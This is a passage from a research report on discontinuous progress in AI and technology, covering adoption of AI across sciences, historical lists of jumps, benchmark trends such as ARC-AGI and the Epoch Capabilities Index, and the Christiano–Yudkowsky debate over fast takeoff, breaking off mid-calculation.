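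People who change fields can shorten the delay. Sutskever worked on Go four years before AlexNet and later joined the AlphaGo project. Sylvain Gelly helped write the Go program MoGo and later co-wrote the Vision Transformer paper. Such people may be scarce. *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem* (Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers who mainly develop AI rarely collaborate with those who apply it. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) reports that people working with AI in neuroscience form a separate community that publishes in a small set of journals.

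### Counting AI across the sciences

Case histories favour famous transfers, so several groups have counted AI papers across whole sciences. *Oil & Water?* (Duede, Dolan and colleagues, 2024) searched abstracts in 20 fields for AI keywords. Bianchini's team used 30 terms related to neural networks, and published a journal version of its study as *Artificial intelligence in science* (2022). *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) used a language model to list the research methods in each abstract, so that a paper merely discussing AI would not count. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for papers that had used or retrained a foundation model, a large pretrained network adaptable to many tasks.

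| Study | Papers | What counts | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duede and colleagues | 77 million, 1985–2022 | An AI keyword in the abstract | Nearly 9% in 2022 |
| Bianchini and colleagues | 260,459 matching papers, 1990–2018 | A neural-network term in the title, keywords or abstract | 2.6% in technology, 1.0% in physical sciences and 0.3% in life sciences in 2018 |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | 227 million, 1960–2024 | AI among the methods in the abstract | 10.7% in physical sciences and engineering, 4.4% in life sciences, 3.8% in health and 2.8% in social sciences and humanities in 2024 |
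| Trišović and colleagues | 522,248 papers citing 1,629 models | Use or retraining of a foundation model | 1.5% in 2024 |

The shares differ mainly because the studies count different things. Castro-Torres and colleagues also divide by the number of papers that report any method, which raises their percentages. But abstracts often leave methods out. When the team checked about 348,000 full papers from one journal, it found AI methods in 7.6% of the papers but only 2.1% of their abstracts.

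All four studies find rapid growth. Duede and colleagues report that the share of papers engaging with AI grew about thirteenfold between 1985 and 2022, and that these papers spread across more of each field's journals. But the more they spread, the more they resembled AI papers in computer science and the less they resembled other papers in their own field. By contrast, Bianchini and colleagues found that publication moved away from computer science. About 70% of neural-network papers in the life sciences also counted as computer science around 1990, but only about 20% did by 2018. Perhaps biologists began publishing this work in their own journals while still writing about it much as computer scientists do.

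Bianchini and colleagues describe growth in two booms, the first around 2005 and the second still under way in 2018, with a lull around 2010. They suggest that early users had high hopes but mostly gave up when they ran into practical difficulties, and that the second boom came after others had solved enough of the problems to show real benefits. In terms of the three delays, the first boom was mostly trials that did not lead to records.

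Castro-Torres and colleagues date sustained growth in the physical sciences and engineering to the late 1980s. Rapid growth in the other sciences began only around 2016, about four years after AlexNet. *From inference to prediction* (2026) compares techniques before and after the end of 2015 and finds that deep learning became more common across fields. Linear and logistic regression became less common in engineering and medicine but held steady in economics and the social sciences.

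By these measures, adoption is still incomplete in almost every field. Trišović and colleagues find the highest use of foundation models in linguistics, at 38% of papers in 2024, followed by computer science at 19%. Not every field needs such a model, and they note for comparison that an estimated 36% of biomedical studies use a microscope.

### Are the delays getting shorter?

The table of three methods shows no clear trend. Tree search reached general game playing in about a year. More than a decade later, transformers took almost three years to reach weather forecasting. But ten hand-picked transfers are too few to settle the question.

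*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) offers better evidence for language models. Trišović tracked the use of 62 models in more than 108,000 papers, counting a paper only if the model helped produce its results. Models released in 2019 peaked in use after 4.0 years, and those released in 2023 after 1.5 years. The data end in 2025, so they can't capture later peaks for models released in 2023. Trišović excluded models whose use was still rising and found that the trend held when she required longer observation periods.

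A shorter time to the peak doesn't necessarily mean that scientists try new models sooner, because use of a model also peaks earlier if a better one replaces it earlier. The average age of the models that scientists use has not fallen. In the 2025 study by Trišović and colleagues, it ranged from 3.3 years in linguistics and chemistry to 6.0 in physics for papers from 2019 to 2024. For papers since 2023 alone, it was higher in ten of twelve fields, unchanged in biology and lower only in economics. This average can rise even while some scientists take up new models faster, because many others keep using image networks from 2015.

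General models have shortened the delay before a method is first tried in a new domain, especially where tasks can be presented as text or pictures and a computer can score the answers. Developers now test a new model on many such benchmarks before release and publish the results on release day. The delay before a method sets a record in the domain can still be long, as it was in planning.

Everyday use of language models has also spread quickly. Trišović cites a survey in which 81% of researchers said they used them, a few years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Much of this use is help with writing or code, which her own count leaves out. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most earlier trends continued with few detectable breaks, apart from changes in the frequency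 of some words. Most people in a field can therefore adopt a tool before it visibly changes their results.

### Shorter delays and smaller jumps

If the trial and record delays shrink, jumps should shrink too, because less unused potential builds up. In the earlier example, the general method improved four times as fast as the engineered one, so a delay of three years produced a jump of nine years. A delay of three months would produce a jump of nine months. Faster progress in general methods could cancel this effect, but a general method would have to improve 37 times as fast as the engineered one to produce a nine-year jump after only three months.

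Testing on release day can't shorten the delay in domains where someone first has to collect physical data, for example by moving real objects with robots or changing genes in real cells. Only 1.9% of the foundation models that Trišović and colleagues catalogued were for robotics. Low use alone doesn't show that a domain is lagging, though. Castro-Torres and colleagues find AI methods in less than 1% of papers in ecology, education, and the arts and humanities, but perhaps these fields have few problems that current methods would solve better.

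Whether the physical domains see a sudden jump may depend on how their data arrive. If laboratories collect data gradually and keep retraining their models, the best results should improve gradually too. If a large dataset becomes public all at once, as ImageNet did in 2009, a domain could lag until somebody trains a suitable model on it, then catch up suddenly.

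## Lists of discontinuities and how many trace to new methods

Most of the jumps described so far come from fields where something remarkable happened. To find out how common jumps are and how often new methods cause them, we need lists that also include less remarkable cases.

### Ten events, fourteen jumps

AI Impacts (2015) looked for discontinuities in 38 measures of technological progress, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. The group asked the public for suggestions, offered a reward for good ones, and mostly investigated cases that looked likely to contain a jump. In 12 of the 38 measures (32%), it found at least one robust jump worth more than a century of earlier progress. Because the selection favored measures with jumps, the group treats such rates as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

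Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, traces these jumps to ten events. The last column applies the definition of an import used here.

| Event | Measures that jumped | Already in use elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Three measures of structure height | No |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Ship tonnage and displacement | No |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Yes, on land |
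| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | Yes, on land |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | No |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads | Yes, over shorter distances |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | No |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | No |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of military payloads | Yes, over shorter distances |
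| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | No |

The ten events produced 14 jumps because one event can cause jumps in several measures. The pyramid accounts for three, and the *Great Eastern* and the flight account for two each. Defining more measures, such as the transatlantic speed of mail, could increase the number of jumps. Grace therefore counts big advances by events, and uses jumps only to calculate what share of measures contain a jump. Including smaller and less certain cases, AI Impacts lists 88 jumps of at least ten years, from 63 events.

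All four imports crossed the Atlantic. A vehicle's speed counts towards a transatlantic record only if the vehicle can cover the whole distance, so a faster kind of vehicle may improve for years before it qualifies. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to get across. An aircraft had raised the record to 288 knots in 1945, so the first missile to cross was bound to beat it by a huge margin. This resembles the earlier model of delay, except that distance rather than neglect kept the new method out. Grace points out that someone who followed both trends could have predicted the jump.

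The other six events had various causes. Nuclear weapons relied on recently discovered physics, while the *Great Eastern* was simply much larger, at about five times the weight of any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve, which seems to fit the earlier warships better.

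Jumps were most common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures. A score on one AI benchmark is arguably more like a product feature than a measure of overall usefulness, so we might expect benchmark scores to jump more often than AI as a whole.

### A less selective list

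To avoid picking technologies because they had jumps, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read about each one and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He found that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the technologies. Guessing that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, he estimated that about 8% of technologies have a large and robust jump, a quarter of AI Impacts' figure.

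Sempere relied on quick, subjective judgements, and he suspects that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. However, he could include jumps that left no good numerical record. The two lists also count different things, since a whole technology such as robotics contains many measures and so has more chances to jump. But when Sempere compared broad technologies with narrow ones, 24% of each had a big discontinuity.

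Neither list covers much AI. AI Impacts investigated only two AI measures, ImageNet and chess ratings, and neither jumped by ten years.

### The chess jump of 2008

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs using thousands of games played on standard computers. From 1985 to 2007, its best program improved by about 50 Elo points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found one notable exception in the record from 1984 to 2018. In 2008, the best program was four years ahead of the trend.

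That year, the association moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook its predecessor. In her 2013 survey, Grace compares the Swedish list with two others that did not change their hardware. Both show large jumps at around the same time, but these are roughly 120 points smaller than the Swedish one. The average program on the Swedish list also gained roughly 120 points that year.

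The trend was 50 points a year, so a program that is four years ahead of it after one year has gained about 250 points. If the new computers accounted for 120 of these, Rybka accounted for the other 130 and was only about a year and a half ahead of the trend. Rybka was also hand-engineered for chess, so this was not a catch-up jump. The best rating then hardly rose for four years, which would have brought the record back close to its old trend.

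AI Impacts' series ends two years before Stockfish adopted a neural network. That change would probably not have been a jump of ten years' progress either, since Stockfish 12 was only a little over two years ahead of where the program's recent progress would have put it.

### Thousands of benchmarks

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results from 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. For each new record, they calculated its share of the benchmark's total improvement:

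share = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first record)

If the record goes from 60 to 62, then 64, then 80, the steps account for 10%, 10% and 80% of the total gain. The team also had a program sort the record curves into three groups by shape. Most benchmarks had too few results for this, so the program sorted only the 1,079 curves with at least five records over at least a year.

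| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little progress | 378 | 35% |
| Little progress, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Late bursts are therefore fairly common but not typical. We can't compare the 22% with AI Impacts' 32%, because the program used only the shape of each curve. A benchmark that stays at 95.0% for three years and then rises to 95.5% can look like a burst, although little has changed.

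Ott and colleagues did not identify the method behind each burst. Large gains in language processing clustered around 2018 and 2019, when pretrained transformers arrived, but vision showed no simple pattern. They cite ImageNet as an example of steady growth, presumably because most of the results in their data come from after AlexNet. Even a jump as well known as AlexNet's can be missed if the data start too late.

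### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models now reach top scores on many benchmarks so quickly that no single benchmark shows a long trend. Epoch AI therefore combines benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty so that old and new models can be compared on one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

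According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

We can estimate the size of this jump from Epoch AI's table of scores. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose from 126.2 to 130.0, or three points a year. Twelve weeks later, o1-mini scored 136.6. That gain would have taken 2.2 years at the earlier rate, so o1-mini was about two years early. At eight points a year, the rate when less certain estimates from before 2023 are included, it was only about seven months early.

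The record has continued to rise quickly, gaining about 13 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve by how well they predict later results. The best one has separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep after the jump. But several smoothly accelerating curves predict nearly as well, so the data don't establish that there was a jump.

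Developers also changed several things within a few months. They used more computation for each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Reinforcement learning had already worked in games, but developers had to work out how to use it to train language models to reason. Like CFR in poker, the resulting method was therefore developed more within its own field than borrowed from another.

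The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI found it in a maths index and in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, but not in WeirdML, where models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have concentrated on maths and programming, partly because computers can check the answers. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change there would be hard to detect.

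The steady trend may not have lasted through 2026. According to the science-visualisation group Globaia, the research organisation METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR cautioned that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

### The leaps on ARC-AGI

Scores on some individual benchmarks have risen much more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests from the ARC Prize Foundation. In ARC-AGI-2, a program must work out a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The best verified score by a general model rose from about 16% in July 2025 to 54% in December. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes ARC-AGI-3 as a test of adapting to unfamiliar interactive environments, which are small games. When the foundation released it in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%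 in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

These scores depend heavily on the harness, the test software that passes the state of the game to the model and manages what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress old material. On one game, no leading model had solved any level beyond the first with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the new settings.

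GPT-6 Astra's result depends just as much on the harness. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the model reached 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", which gives it access to OpenAI's own memory features. The 37-point gap between the two harnesses is larger than the 32-point gain from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra.

Percentages can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose that a model solves a share p of the puzzles and that its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise by one unit a month. Its score could then go from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, with the biggest gains in the middle. We can convert the three ARC-AGI-3 scores in the same way:

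| Period in 2026 | Percentage points per month | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|
| March to July | 7 | 1.1 |
| July to September | 24 | 1.0 |

Progress more than tripled in speed and GPT-6 Astra arrived three months early when measured in percentage points, but it was on trend in log-odds. This is only an illustration, because the scores also depend on how efficiently a program plays and may not be fully comparable.

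*General capability* argues that no common measure of AI ability has natural units. Elo at least predicts who will win, but distances on Epoch's index, like those on IQ tests, depend on the assumptions of the statistical model. Benchmark designers also tend to choose tasks that current AI models fail, so scores on a new test often start near zero and have plenty of room to jump.

The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models instead. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it measures how well a model predicts text. Using it doesn't require anyone to choose puzzles, but developers measure it before training the models to reason, so it would miss the main change of 2024.

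Targeted effort probably also contributed to the leaps. Computers can score ARC-AGI puzzles automatically, so developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on similar ones. Between June and December 2025, the best ARC-AGI-2 score more than tripled, while Epoch's index rose by 7.6 points, close to its usual pace. Developers may have concentrated on these puzzles, but the same gap would appear if models had reached the range where small gains in ability raise the ARC-AGI-2 score sharply.

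The leaps resemble catch-up in that GPT-5.6 Sol had unused potential, as OpenAI showed when it tripled the model's score by changing two settings. But no outside method overtook the work of specialists, and ARC-AGI-3 was too new for specialists to have a long record of work on it.

### Counting the episodes

The next table lists the episodes from this and earlier sections in which a record was broken. "Lead" means how far the new method was ahead of the earlier trend when it took the record.

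| Episode | Method | Earlier effort | Lead in years | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, tree search, 2006 | Home-grown | Small teams, 30 years | About 0 | Slope |
| Limit poker, CFR, 2007 | Home-grown | A few research groups | Almost 3 | Step |
| Chess, Rybka and new hardware, 2008 | Home-grown | Many programmers, decades | 4 | Step |
| Speech, deep acoustic models, 2009–2011 | Home-grown | Large laboratories, decades | About 0 | Slope |
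| Image classification, 2012 | Mostly imported | Many groups, two contests | 3–6 | Both |
| Object detection, 2013 | Imported | Many groups, yearly contests | 1–4 | Both |
| Segmentation, 2014 | Imported | Several groups, yearly contests | About 2 | Both |
| Face verification, 2014 | Imported | Many groups | About 0 | Slope |
| Pose estimation, 2014 | Imported | Several groups | No trend | Step |
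| Limit poker, Cepheus, 2014 | Home-grown | Dozens of groups and hobbyists | 7 (log scale) | Step |
| Go, neural networks, 2015 | Imported | Small teams, decades | 1–3 | Both |
| Medical images, 2016 | Imported | Companies and universities, decades | No trend | Unclear |
| No-limit poker, 2017 | Partly imported | Several research groups | No trend | Step |
| Language understanding, 2018 | Partly imported | Many groups | About 0 | Slope |
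| Protein structure, 2018 and 2020 | Partly imported | Many groups, contests since 1994 | 2, then 4 more | Steps |
| Chess, neural evaluation, 2020 | Imported | Many programmers, decades | About 2 | Step |
| Weather forecasting, from 2022 | Imported | National agencies, decades | Up to 10, doubtful | Unclear |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Home-grown | Large companies | ½–2 | Both |
| Small data tables, by 2025 | Imported | Many groups, decades | No trend | Unclear |
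| Time series, by 2025 | Imported | Many groups, decades | No trend | Unclear |
| Planning, 2026 | Imported | Research groups, decades | No trend | Small step |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | No single new method | New test | 0–¼ | Unclear |

In eleven of these episodes, the record was at least a year ahead of its trend on some reasonable scale. Seven of these apparent jumps (64%) involved a method that was at least partly imported. That majority isn't convincing, because even if the eleven were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere between about 30% and 90%. No record was reliably ten or more years ahead, although AlphaGo Zero came close two years after neural networks first took the Go record.

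The share also depends on how we define domains and which cases we include. If computer vision is a single domain, then image classification, detection and segmentation no longer count as imports, and the share falls to four of eleven. If we instead leave out weather forecasting, where the estimate comes from NOAA's comparison with its own older models, the share is six of ten.

All seven imports were neural networks. If we count events instead of jumps, as Grace does, they could be a single event, the spread of deep learning, which showed up in seven records. We can therefore learn a lot about deep learning from the table, but very little about how often new general methods cause jumps.

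The table probably makes imported methods look more powerful than they are, because its cases were selected for fame. Of the nine imported or partly imported methods that can be compared with a trend, seven were at least a year ahead of it. But the table leaves out fields where the general method did not take the record. Adding four of these fields (satisfiability, routing, NetHack and gene perturbations) changes seven of nine to seven of 13. Among the home-grown methods, four of six were at least a year ahead, so imports are not clearly more likely to produce a jump.

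People are also more likely to remember a jump when outsiders beat the specialists, because that makes a better story than a specialist improving an old program. Rybka's jump is in the table only because AI Impacts examined a complete rating list, and specialists may have made other jumps of that size that went unnoticed. Randomly sampling the 241 burst curves that Ott and colleagues found, and tracing each sampled burst to its cause, would give a fairer estimate.

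## Do catch-up jumps count as evidence for fast takeoff?

A fast takeoff would be an abrupt shift from modestly capable AI to AI that transforms the world, without a long period in which people widely use slightly weaker systems. Some forecasters see catch-up jumps as small examples of what will happen to AI as a whole. Others think the jumps depended on conditions that no longer hold in the most important AI research. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this in a series of written discussions in late 2021.

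In 2018, Christiano proposed counting takeoff as slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In 2021, he put the probability of a fast takeoff by this test at about 30%, and the probability of the more extreme events that Yudkowsky expects at 10% to 20%.

### Christiano: jumps get rarer as a field grows

Christiano's argument rests on two general claims. If a goal is obviously valuable, many people will try many different approaches to it. In fields where people spend a lot of money, most progress is gradual, because somebody has usually made the easy improvements already.

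He accepts that new methods replace old ones, but he thinks a new method usually starts out worse than the old one and needs work to catch up. In a small field, nobody pays attention to the new method until it beats the record, whereas in a large field people notice its promise and invest in it earlier, so anyone following the field can see its performance approaching the old method's.

Christiano describes this as the difference between an innovation and an industry. Computer Go was still at the innovation stage when DeepMind, a large laboratory, took over from individual programmers, and he thinks AlphaGo's lead of some years is to be expected from such a change. A similar change could happen again. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world had spent $100 billion in total on AI research and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

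Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could end very quickly. In the fastest version he finds plausible, AI output doubles every year until AI systems take over the research, and the next doublings take six months, three months and so on. Those periods add up to one year, after which the model no longer makes sense. He mainly claims that slower improvement would come first, and that an AI that could improve itself enormously in a day would arrive years after one that needed a month to do the same.

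### Yudkowsky: steady investment doesn't guarantee steady results

Yudkowsky thinks this argument conflates the technology, what it can do, and its effect on the world. AlphaGo contained few new ideas compared with earlier AI, but it broke the trend in Go. Similarly, the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these did not fly 80% as well.

Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have very similar brains, yet only humans build nuclear power stations. Natural selection favoured skills such as chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, but the resulting minds could also do physics and engineering. He concludes that a fairly small change to a mind can make it far more general, and that AI researchers may find such a change.

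Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting apes for usefulness. Technologies often change abruptly on measures that nobody is trying to improve, but AI developers will be trying to improve usefulness directly. Yudkowsky answers that evolution still shows that such a step is possible, whatever it was selecting for.

He also expects regulation and institutional inertia to limit the economic effects of weaker AI. A self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations is worth little, and designing a vaccine faster doesn't help much if approval takes years. So he thinks the economy could grow at its normal rate until an AI is powerful enough to get around these obstacles, in which case steady growth would not be evidence that AI was still weak.

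Ajeya Cotra, who took part in one of the discussions, pointed out that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about the technology than it seemed. Yudkowsky thought AI might take anywhere from two hours to two years to go from subhuman to superhuman. Christiano ruled out two hours and thought roughly two years was likely. Much of their disagreement was about how much the world would already have changed because of earlier systems.

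### What would each have predicted?

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept describing past events as surprises for the other side without saying what he expected next. In November 2021, Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero might be a clear counterexample. This new program learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. One outside estimate was that even the more efficient version of MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, would have needed about four times as much experience to play as well.

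Christiano was not very surprised by EfficientZero. MuZero had never held the record for learning from so little play, and the program that held it came from a small academic group. He guessed that the amount of experience programs needed had fallen about fourfold after one year's work, twofold after the next, and fourfold again with EfficientZero. He might have given an advance like this a 10% chance. He argued that such events will happen now and then, so one has to count the ordinary results too.

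Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed in advance about whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this at most an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of at least two. But the forecasts were about how soon AI would reach that level, not whether it would get there in one jump. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had missed a gold medal by a single point.

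### Hanson, AI Impacts and Byrnes on simple ideas

The economist Robin Hanson, who has debated Yudkowsky since 2008, thinks most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances. In 2018 he argued that AI research is probably no lumpier than other research, meaning that it depends no more on a few big advances. His evidence was that citations are distributed similarly in different academic fields after adjusting for each field's average. This evidence is indirect, since citations measure attention as well as importance. A few papers also get a very large share of the citations in every field, so AI research could be no lumpier than other research and still produce a rare, very large advance.

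Hanson also disputed what AlphaGo Zero showed. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list. In his view, a machine as broadly capable as a person would need a great many tools, so one more impressive tool is little evidence of how close such a machine is.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the possibility that a single algorithm is enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. If intelligence were simple, researchers might discover it in one or a few steps, each worth a great deal. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and large discontinuities are still rare. It would find the argument convincing only if intelligence were unusually simple even among inventions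 and very simple inventions tended to cause jumps.

AI Impacts is similarly cautious about AlphaZero, the program that learned Go, chess and shogi with one procedure. It asks whether anyone had seriously tried to make one system play several games before, because a first serious attempt can easily look like a leap. A single jump among many AI records would also be little help in predicting where the next one will occur.

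However, the group would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI progress had included at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already worked to improve. AlphaGo Zero comes close to meeting this condition. Christiano's best guess is that it was around ten years ahead of the trend, although mostly small teams had worked on Go before.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work more like a brain, argued in 2025 for a version of the one-algorithm view. He expects superintelligence to come from a learning method closer to the human brain's, not from large language models, and thinks a small group could develop it. In his view, the method would look irrelevant until it nearly worked, because language models would do every useful task better. Byrnes guesses that getting from that point to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less.

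This would remove Christiano's early warning, since nobody would see a second curve approaching. Earlier episodes only partly support Byrnes's scenario. Three people built AlexNet, so a small group can change a field. But tree search in Go and GPT in language both started at about the level of the best older systems, and their successors moved far ahead only after further work. Byrnes's new method would also be invented rather than imported from another field, so catch-up jumps are not direct examples of his scenario.

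### Which fields were crowded?

During the 2021 debate, a commenter objected that Christiano's theory may be impossible to refute. If a small team suddenly succeeds, a defender can always say that its field was uncrowded. Few people were trying to build aeroplanes when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many more were working on flight if we count balloons and airships. Likewise, if a small group built transformative AI with some "Technology X", a defender could say that few people had been working on Technology X, even though the field of AI was crowded.

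Christiano replies by drawing the boundary around what people want done rather than the method. He would be surprised if a neglected technology suddenly overtook the best existing way of doing something people care about a lot, even something as broad as making money. He says the same objection would apply to solar panels, rockets and semiconductors. If neglected technologies often overtook established ones, these cases would make up a large share of technological progress, and he thinks they make up only a small share.

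This helps, but people can still disagree about how much they care about a task. Yudkowsky cited AlphaFold 2, which shocked specialists in a field that had held regular contests since 1994. Christiano answered that he didn't know how many people worked on protein structure, and guessed that the result was not worth much. If people can call a field unimportant after a jump happens there, the theory is again hard to refute.

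The commenter also suggested that a new idea more often changes the rate of progress than causes an immediate jump, because its first version tends to be only slightly better than what already exists. Many of the histories in this report fit that description. This pattern makes jumps rarer, but it doesn't make old trends any safer to extrapolate.

To test Christiano's theory fairly, someone would have to decide which fields are neglected before seeing the results. For each of, say, 200 tasks, they could record the best score, the number of people working full-time to improve it, annual spending, the computing power used, and the estimated value of a much better system. Suppose half the tasks had fewer than ten full-time researchers and the other half had more than 500. If jumps of five years or more were about equally common in both halves, Christiano would be wrong. The list would have to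 include tasks with no jumps, and nobody could reclassify a task later.

In 2021, Christiano ranked fields from least to most crowded: learning Atari games from little play, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected anything close to transformative AI to be much more crowded than computer vision in 2021. He said a big success from a clever idea in a neglected area would seriously challenge his view, and more so the closer it came to transformative AI.

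The episodes in this report give his theory modest support. Speech recognition, which large laboratories had worked on for decades, showed almost no jump when deep networks arrived. Face verification and language understanding also showed almost none. The largest jump eventually came in Go, where small teams had done most of the work. But records in protein structure and limit poker also got several years ahead of the trend, even though many groups were active in both. These descriptions of earlier effort are also rough, and come from people who already knew the results.

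### When many small advances add up

In 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a more detailed reason to expect smooth progress in general AI. Developers were already spending billions of dollars a year and employing thousands of researchers. An effort that large splits into many smaller problems. If the problems depend on one another, a sudden solution to one has a limited effect because the others still hold the system back. If progress on one can make up for slow progress on another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, so good and bad luck partly cancel out.

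The second case can be put into numbers. Suppose that there are n problems, that each contributes one unit of progress a year on average, and that each contribution typically varies by one unit. The variation in the total, as a share of its average, is then

variation = √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Here ρ is the correlation between the contributions. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

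| Correlation between problems | Variation with 1 problem | Variation with 100 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 71% |

With 100 unrelated problems, a year in which their total contribution was twice the average would be extremely rare. If the contributions had a correlation of 0.2 with each other and the variation followed a bell curve, it would happen in about one year in seventy. The Google DeepMind argument therefore depends on contributions being largely unrelated, but general methods make them related. Deep learning, for example, improved results in vision, speech, Go and protein structure prediction within about a decade.

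Deep learning didn't improve every field at once. Object detection changed about a year after AlexNet, Go after three years and protein structure prediction after six. Differences in data, hardware and the work of adapting the method spread the gains over time, so AI as a whole progressed more smoothly than any one field. A future method that worked everywhere without adaptation would not spread its gains this way.

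Shah's team also cites evidence from language models. Researchers could predict a larger model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation that model needed. Individual tasks were harder to predict. Some showed sudden gains, but accuracy almost never rose from chance to over 90% in one step.

The Google DeepMind argument excludes a large paradigm shift. A completely different approach to AI could bring new problems and a different rate of progress, and the team says it would then have to rethink its safety plans from scratch. Byrnes expects such a shift. The smoothness argument can't rule it out, because the calculation covers only work within the current approach.

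### How much a jump should change our minds

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a jump should raise the probability of fast takeoff. We start with a prior probability and ask how likely the jump would be if takeoff will be fast, and how likely if it will be slow:

probability after = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the prior, a is the probability of the observation if takeoff will be fast, and b is its probability if takeoff will be slow. The prior of 30% matches Christiano's 2021 estimate, and the other numbers below are illustrative.

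| Observation | If fast (a) | If slow (b) | Probability of fast takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps in neglected fields | 0.9 | 0.8 | 33% |
| Jumps in heavily worked fields | 0.5 | 0.1 | 68% |
| No jumps in heavily worked fields | 0.5 | 0.9 | 19% |

Jumps in neglected fields hardly change the probability of fast takeoff, because both sides of the debate expect them. Jumps in heavily worked fields would more than double it, because Christiano's theory predicts that they should be rare. For the same reason, a careful search of those fields that found no jumps should lower the probability.

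People who agree that a jump happened can still draw quite different conclusions from it if they disagree about whether the field was neglected. Suppose protein structure prediction jumps, and we think the field is equally likely to have been neglected or heavily worked. The average likelihood of the jump is then 0.7 if takeoff will be fast and 0.45 if it will be slow, which raises the probability of fast takeoff to 40%. Someone certain that the field was neglected would raise it only to 33%, while someone certain that it was heavily worked would raise it to 68%.

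It's also easy to count the same evidence several times. Deep learning was behind all seven apparent jumps that used an imported or partly imported method. Counting them as seven independent observations from neglected fields would apply the first row of the table seven times and raise the probability from 30% to 49%. If they are a single event, the probability rises only to 33%.

Yudkowsky could object that this calculation leaves out his main point. He doesn't need jumps in heavily worked fields if the decisive step towards general intelligence will itself come from a neglected one. Let q be the probability that it does, and suppose that takeoff would then be fast with a probability of 60%, compared with 10% otherwise. The overall probability is

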